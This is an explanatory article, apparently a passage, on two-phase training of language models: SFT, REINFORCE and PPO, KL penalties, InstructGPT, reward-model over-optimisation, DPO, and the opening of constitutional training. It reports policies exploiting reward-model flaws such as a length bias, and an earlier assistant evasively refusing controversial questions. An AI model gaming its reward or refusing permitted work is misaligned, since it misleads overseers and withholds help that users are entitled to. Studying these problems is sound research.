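# Training language models on their own outputs: the two-phase pattern of RLHF and its variants

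## How two-phase training of language models works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. It starts with a pretrained model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and trains it further in two phases. In the first, developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. In the second, the model generates its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the best-known early example. Many later methods keep the two phases in this order but use other models or automatic checks where InstructGPT used people.

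The model that users talk to is trained in two phases. Textbooks often count three steps because they include the training of a separate reward model, which predicts people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places this step between the two phases.

### Text generation as a series of choices

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw yields a token that marks the end. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

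$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_{<2})\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_{<T})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $T$ for the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ is the reinforcement learning symbol for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished answer as a trajectory.

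A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering. Lambert's example is the question "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may follow with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual first phase, deals with this by raising the probability of given example answers. For a demonstration $y^*$ the loss, the quantity that training lowers, is

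$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

A token that the model gives probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to this sum, while a token at 0.9 adds only 0.1. Pretraining uses the same loss. Lambert explains that the main differences are the data and the masking. The SFT sum leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions.

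### Exposure bias

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding words, $y^*_{<t}$, but when it answers a user, it predicts each token from its own. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose all the demonstrations are correct solutions to arithmetic problems, and the model, working alone, writes that 7 × 8 is 54. It must now continue from a text unlike any in its training data, and no demonstration shows how to notice and correct such a mistake, so further errors become more likely.

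Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors accumulate and make the generated text worse, and that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts existing text, doesn't capture the decline. In an experiment from *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), a model trained on Wikipedia text was given passages with their words shuffled and wrote fairly good continuations, which should have been badly garbled if errors compounded. This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, but it may not hold for proofs, because a proof probably can't recover from a wrong line as easily as an encyclopedia article can from a bad sentence.

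Text is on-policy if the current model sampled it and off-policy if it came from a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model, so demonstrations are off-policy.

One fix is to feed the model some of its own words during SFT while keeping the demonstration as the target. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this can teach the model to repeat words. If the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk" so far, the target for the next position is still "walk", so the model learns to write it twice. Once the model is writing the text, a fixed reference no longer fits, so training needs a way to judge what the model wrote.

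### The second phase: sample, score, update

The second phase repeats a short loop. The model samples an answer to a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a number $r(x,y)$, and an update changes the weights so that answers with high scores become more probable. The aim is the highest possible average score $J(\theta)$, and the basic policy gradient, known as REINFORCE, gives the direction in which to change the weights:

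$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The sum on the right is the change in weights that would make the sampled answer more probable. The factor in front is the answer's score minus a baseline $b$, usually an average score, so the update makes an answer more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below. For example, if the model samples four answers to an arithmetic problem and only one is right, with a score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.25. The factor is then 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Subtracting the baseline does not change the expected direction of the update, but it makes the estimate from a few samples much less noisy.

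If a demonstration replaces the sampled answer and the factor is set to 1, the expression becomes the SFT update. Ranzato and colleagues likewise observe that the sampled word serves as a stand-in for the target word. Unlike in SFT, the text is on-policy, so the model gets corrections in the situations it creates for itself. The factor can also be negative, whereas a demonstration can only show what to do. Because the score enters the formula as a plain number, it does not have to be differentiated and can come from a person, another model or a computer program.

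### Imitation before reward: Go and translation

Imitating first and reinforcing afterwards is older than RLHF. AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind beat the European Go champion 5–0, was built this way. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts in 30 million positions, and it picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time on positions held out from training. They then copied its weights into a second network and had that network play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The two update rules are nearly identical:

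$$\Delta\sigma\propto\frac{\partial\log p_\sigma(a\mid s)}{\partial\sigma}\qquad\qquad\Delta\rho\propto\frac{\partial\log p_\rho(a\mid s)}{\partial\rho}\,z$$

On the left, $a$ is the human's move in position $s$. On the right, $a$ is the network's own move and $z$ is the result of the game. After self-play, the network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator, but the imitator was better at proposing moves for the finished program's search. Silver and colleagues thought this was presumably because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning aims for the single best move.

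In language the order began as a necessity. Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge from random weights, and the arithmetic explains why. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words there are some $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences, and a model that picks at random will practically never hit on one worth rewarding. Training on reference texts cuts the effective choice at each word from about 10,000 to about 50. So they trained on references first. Then they let the model write the last two or three words of each sentence under REINFORCE, then a few more, until it was writing the whole sentence. (A modern pretrained model starts far from random, so the result does not show that it needs demonstrations.)

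On German–English translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with a reference translation, from 17.74 to 20.73. The cruder method, which mixes in the model's own words but keeps the reference as the target, achieved most of that gain without the reward, scoring 20.12. On summarisation, the cruder method slightly lowered the score on a similar overlap measure, from 13.01 to 12.18, while training on the reward raised it to 16.22.

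Google ran into the other difficulty, the quality of the score. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model trained on reference translations until it stopped improving, then refined to score higher on a sentence-level variant of BLEU. English–French BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92, but English–German fell from 24.67 to 24.60. Google then asked human raters to grade English–French translations from combinations of eight such models on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it, even though BLEU had risen again. With a sample of only 500 sentences, the test could have missed a small real gain. Google nevertheless left the second phase out of its experiments on production data.

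### KL divergence and the pull towards the start

Training that pushes hard on an imperfect score can move a model a long way for little real benefit. The usual safeguard is a penalty on distance from a frozen reference model, normally the result of the first phase. The training objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

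where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the answer depends on which of them does the averaging. For a target distribution $P$ and a trained model $Q$,

$$\text{forward: }\;\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}\qquad\text{reverse: }\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}$$

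Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the model's distribution equals the target's. As *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) explains, forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero on something the target produces. Reverse KL grows without limit as the target's probability approaches zero on something the model produces.

A small example shows the effect. A sentence containing "you" has two good German translations, one formal (*Sie*) and one informal (*du*), and one bad translation that mixes the two. The target gives each good version a probability of 0.495 and the mixture 0.01. Suppose that a small model cannot reproduce this and has to settle for one of two approximations:

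| | Formal | Informal | Mixed | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The spread-out model scores much better on forward KL. The concentrated model almost never produces the informal translation, which the target produces half the time, and that alone adds 0.495 × ln(0.495/0.01), or about 1.93, to its sum. The concentrated model scores better on reverse KL, because the spread-out model produces the faulty mixture a third of the time, which adds 0.333 × ln(0.333/0.01), or about 1.17. So a limited model trained on forward KL tends to cover everything the target does but also produce some bad outputs in between, while one trained on reverse KL tends to settle on one good answer.

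The rule does not apply to a model that can match the target, since such a model would reach zero on both measures. Reverse KL also contains a term that rewards variety, so moving the concentrated model's last 2% of probability onto the formal translation would raise its reverse KL from 0.63 to 0.70. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) develops the point about variety.

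The two directions line up with the two phases. Minimising forward KL is the same as SFT on samples from the target, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes. The penalised objective of the second phase is a reverse KL in disguise. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the derivation, which starts from the policy that maximises the objective:

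$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ equals $\beta\log Z$ minus the penalised objective, raising the objective is the same as lowering this reverse KL. A smaller $\beta$ makes differences in score change the probabilities more. If one answer scores 0.2 more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 1.2 when $\beta$ is 1. Because the formula multiplies by the reference probability, an answer that the first phase left very improbable needs a very large advantage in score to become common.

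Using on-policy text and using reverse KL are separate choices. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied them independently while training small student models to match larger teachers on three reasoning tasks. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the training text and 73% when the teacher did. Forward KL gave 71–73% whichever model wrote the text, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and worked better on the student's own text. On-policy text did help on harder versions of an arithmetic task. These results count against treating on-policy text as an advantage in itself, but they do not settle the case for RLHF, because the experiments used a teacher instead of a reward-based second phase.

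### Five questions to ask of any method

Methods that follow the two-phase pattern differ in their answers to five questions.

1. Where do the demonstrations come from? People can write them, or a stronger model, or an earlier version of the model in training. They largely determine which answers the model is able to sample when the second phase begins.
2. Which model writes the second-phase text? If it is the current model, training reaches the mistakes that this model really makes, but someone has to pay for fresh samples throughout. Off-policy text is reusable.
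3. What scores the text? It may be a reward model, a judge model with written instructions, an automatic check of the final answer, or the probabilities that a teacher model assigns. Google's raters are a reminder that a rising score and a better answer can come apart.
4. Does the score cover the whole answer or each token? With one score per answer, the policy gradient applies the same weight to every token, including the wrong turns in an answer that came out right. A score per token is far more informative, but the scorer has to be able to judge unfinished text.
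5. What keeps the model near its start? A KL penalty is the standard device. Google's translation system instead kept a small share of the first-phase loss in the second phase. Plain caution with the step size may do much of the work: in the experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, average performance on unrelated tasks moved by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher, with much smaller differences between on-policy and off-policy text.

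## InstructGPT: demonstrations, then human preferences

InstructGPT is GPT-3 after both phases of training. The pretrained GPT-3 continued text fluently but often failed to do what users asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of InstructGPT with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network). They took the method from two earlier OpenAI projects with narrower aims.

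Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people choose the best of four continuations of a text. About 5,000 choices were enough to teach GPT-2 a cheerful style, and people then preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned a model on summaries by the posts' own writers, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, and trained the model further on a reward learned from those comparisons. Evaluators preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only the supervised phase. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford an equally expensive set of demonstrations, so the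 result doesn't show which kind of data improves a model more for the same money.

### Three steps, two phases

InstructGPT extended the task from summarization to nearly any prompt that OpenAI's customers submitted. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Training had three steps.

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations. The training set had 12,725 prompts, most of them also by the contractors, and GPT-3 learned from the answers by SFT.
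2. For another 33,207 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers sampled from the models. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. A reward model learned from these pairs to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. (In RLAIF, a model makes the comparisons instead.)
3. The policy wrote its own answers to 31,144 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable. This step needed no new human labels.

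Only steps 1 and 3 change the model that users get, so they are the two phases. The same 6-billion-parameter reward model from step 2 scored the outputs of policies of all three sizes, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one was unstable.

The reward model has to come after the first phase because the contractors mostly ranked answers from first-phase models. It therefore learned to compare answers like those the policy writes when reinforcement learning begins. Developers can repeat steps 2 and 3, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's answers, but Ouyang and colleagues collected only a small part of their data this way.

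### From rankings to a reward

People find it hard to give an answer a consistent grade but can usually say which of two they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

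Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model $r_\phi$ learns by making the observed choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair of responses adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards to give the contractors' demonstrations an average of 0.

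A single reward scale can't represent every group's preferences. If most people in a group prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no set of scores for the three will match all of those majorities. Disagreement between individuals also limits what a reward model can learn. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test that split them into five groups and trained each reward model on four, the models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups with 72% accuracy and those of contractors in the remaining group with 70%.

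### PPO and the KL penalty

The second phase doesn't use the reward model's score alone. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, here the model at the start of reinforcement learning:

$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term, averaged over the policy's own answers, is $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence, so this is the penalised objective from the previous section. InstructGPT used $\beta=0.02$, so an answer that training has made a thousand times more probable than it was under the reference model receives a penalty of $0.02\times\ln 1000$, or about 0.14. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its text close to the text the reward model was trained on.

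The update rule is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). REINFORCE assumes that the current model has just written the text, which would make a batch of samples stale after one update. PPO gets several updates out of a batch by limiting how much each can gain from changing the model. For every token it compares the probability under the model in training with the probability under the model that wrote the sample, and it maximises

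$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things turned out than expected. If it is positive, raising the token's probability pays only until the ratio reaches 1.2. If it is negative, lowering the probability pays only until the ratio reaches 0.8. InstructGPT got eight updates from each batch of 512 answers in this way. The expectation comes from a value model, another 6-billion-parameter network that forecasts the final reward from unfinished text and so plays the part of the baseline $b$ in REINFORCE. (GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, does without this extra network.)

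### The best policy under the penalty

The previous section gave the formula for the policy that maximises this objective. To derive it, start from the quantity to maximise for one prompt:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

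Dividing the denominator by its sum over all answers, $Z$, gives the distribution $\pi^*$ from that formula, and the objective becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. This is highest when the policy equals $\pi^*$, which is obtained by multiplying the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalising.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the best one is also the rarest:

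| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1 the unnormalised weights are 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15. Answer B ends up slightly more likely than C, even though C has twice the reward, because C started with a third of B's probability. Halving β squares the factors $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives C two thirds of the total. Always giving answer C would earn a reward of 2, but at β = 1 the penalty would be ln 10, or 2.30, so the net score would be −0.30. The best policy scores 0.77, and the reference model scores 0.5.

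In the formula, an answer with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. A language model never assigns exactly zero, and at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, an answer a million times less probable than another would need a reward only 0.28 higher to become equally probable. But the formula describes the result of unlimited training, and in practice the policy has to write an answer before the scorer can reward it. InstructGPT's second phase sampled 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, roughly eight per prompt, so a one-in-a-million answer would almost never appear. On a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found their policies well short of the formula's optimum after two million samples, though more training largely closed the gap.

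One reason for the first phase is that demonstrations make good answers common enough to sample. Ziegler and colleagues also found that the starting point shapes the result. When they applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without demonstrations, it learned to summarise by copying whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. When the same training followed a supervised phase, the rates were 6% and 30%.

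Raters nonetheless preferred the copying model, by 80% to 20% on Reddit posts and 74% to 26% on news. Copying had an advantage because a sentence taken from the article is usually true. In a check of 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, against 11 and 20 for the model with both phases. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that raters were using copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Their result is good evidence that the first phase affects the outcome of the second, but not that it always raises the final score.

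### What each phase added

Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising a document, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented facts, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

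SFT alone accounts for part of the gain. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given the helpful prompt, and InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73% of the time. The choice of demonstrations also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. These copies won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the SFT model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations that were closer to what customers wanted.

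On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, almost all the improvement came from the second phase. GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers to 25% of the questions, the SFT model to 27% and InstructGPT to 69%. The gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT was much smaller when the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, at 24% and 32% respectively.

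These comparisons don't hold human effort constant. The second phase used rankings for 33,000 more prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues did not test what a similar amount of work on demonstrations would have achieved. The second phase also took far more computation. The complete training of the largest InstructGPT used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for the SFT model. Both are small compared with the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

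The second phase also trained the contractors' habits into the model. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They had also told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, even for potentially harmful requests, and InstructGPT accordingly followed harmful instructions well. When prompted for maximally biased and offensive text, it had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

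### The alignment tax

Training on customers' prompts made the model worse at some other tasks, a decline known as the alignment tax. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
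| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx is the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. During reinforcement learning it also practises predicting ordinary pretraining text, through an extra term in the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

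With $\gamma=27.8$ and eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer, most of the losses disappeared and contractors liked the answers about as much as before. But on DROP without worked examples, PPO-ptx still scored 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. The SFT model had already fallen to 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause of that loss.

A stronger KL penalty did not have the same effect. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times the usual value, and used GPT-3 as the reference. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty only measures change in the answers to training prompts, so it does not directly protect a skill, such as translation, that those prompts rarely call for.

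### When the reward model stops being a good guide

A policy that trains long enough against a reward model will find answers that the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and had people evaluate the summaries. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first, then less. Under the strongest optimisation, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

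Mapping this decline in detail would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. On these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and watched the gold score. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

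$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve rises, peaks at $\ln d=a/b-1$ and then falls. With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20, and by 148 it is back to zero. If $b$ is 0.3, the peak is 3.1 and comes at a KL divergence of about 106. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $a$, so they tolerated more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training, yet their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

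Random error in the reward model alone would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the true reward grows more slowly than the proxy but never declines. The decline suggests a different pattern of error. Stiennon and colleagues found one possible example in their own reward model, a bias towards length, which a policy can exploit repeatedly. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

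The KL penalty was a weaker safeguard than its role in the objective suggests. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending the run early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. InstructGPT's human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The two findings are compatible because, in a run of fixed length, the penalty determines how far the policy moves.

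All of this relies on a model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues also found no equally clear scaling law for the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses that gap and studies how much over-optimisation lowers the performance training can reach.

### DPO: the same objective without sampling

The formula for the best policy also works backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

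$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any policy can thus be read as the best response to some reward. Calculating that reward requires $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too large to compute. But Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. In the example with three answers, at β = 1, the log-ratio is ln(0.34/0.1) = 1.23 for answer C and ln(0.28/0.6) = −0.77 for answer A. The difference is 2, the same as the difference between their rewards.

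Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats $\beta$ times this log-ratio as the policy's implied reward, $s_\theta$. It then trains the policy on the reward model's loss, with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers the probability of the rejected one. The update is strongest when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that models could degenerate without this weighting.

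DPO trains on a stored set of comparisons, without a separate reward model, a value model or fresh answers. It keeps the first phase, since the SFT model normally serves as both starting point and reference. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning on the preferred answers. In their tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and was as good or better at summaries and single-turn dialogue.

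Over-optimisation also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences, shows the same rise and fall under DPO and related methods. Gao and colleagues' curve fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as their curve, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall than for its exact shape. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can improve while both answers become less probable. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared.

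### Why fresh samples still help

If DPO reaches the same optimum, reinforcement learning seems needlessly indirect. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO give the same result, with any amount of data, if reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards, the optimisation is exact and the model can reach the best policy. Sampling new answers can't add information about what people want either, because the reward model that labels those answers was trained only on the same comparisons.

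In practice, sampling still helped. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using DPO throughout to keep the update rule the same. For the version with fresh samples, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, this version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's, whatever fraction of the comparisons they used. A round of fresh samples also improved a model already trained with DPO, without new human labels.

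Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Both versions used the same number of training steps and the same form of KL penalty. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the sampled answers barely changed the result, which counts against the idea that extra text makes the optimisation easier. They also doubt the usual argument that the model learns to recover from its own mistakes, because a language model can't take back tokens it has already produced.

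They settled on a different explanation, that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model only has to learn to judge, and reinforcement learning then searches among policies that score well under a simple reward model. DPO has to learn to write summaries directly from the comparisons, which is harder with limited data. In support of this, reward models that gave one score to a whole summary predicted unseen preferences better than models that built the score from token probabilities, as DPO does. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

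If this account is right, the advantage should vanish where judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, fresh samples raised the win rate by only about 1 point. They gave no gain when quality was measured by ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with one particular human summary. A model would need that summary to judge by this standard, and if it had the summary, it could copy it out.

Neither test is decisive. Two-word summaries also leave almost no room for errors to build up, so exposure bias could explain the same result. The ROUGE-L test avoids that problem, but a learned reward model may be poor at predicting overlap with a text it has never seen, in which case any method that relied on it would gain little. The account does fit the teacher experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, where training on the student's own text brought no general advantage. There the teacher supplied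 the target probabilities directly, so the training didn't need a reward model learned from limited comparisons.

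## Anthropic's constitutional training: written principles in both phases

InstructGPT relied on people in both phases. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced part of that human work with a language model guided by a short list of written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) calls this list a constitution. The principles covered only harmful content, and people still judged which answers were helpful.

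Anthropic developed constitutional training to address a fault in its earlier assistant, which had learned from human comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. That assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had preferred evasive answers to harmful requests, so RLHF had made such answers common.

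### First phase: critique and revision

The process starts with a model that RLHF has trained on human judgements of helpfulness alone, so it will try to help with almost anything. This model writes the demonstrations.

1. The helpful model answers a prompt that someone designed to provoke harmful output. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer in that light. The critique in this case was that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
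3. The program asks for a new answer without the harmful content, and the model now advises against the hacking.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with newly drawn principles until there are four revisions.
5. A pretrained model learns by SFT to give the revised answers to the original prompts.

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. Each prompt had four revisions, for a total of about 731,000. To preserve helpfulness, they added two unrevised answers from the helpful model for each of 135,296 harmless requests.

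The training examples in step 5 omit the principles and critiques. The model is trained to produce, without instructions, an answer that another model produced with them, which is a kind of context distillation. The omission also explains OpenAI's later criticism that the model receives only labels, not the principles themselves.

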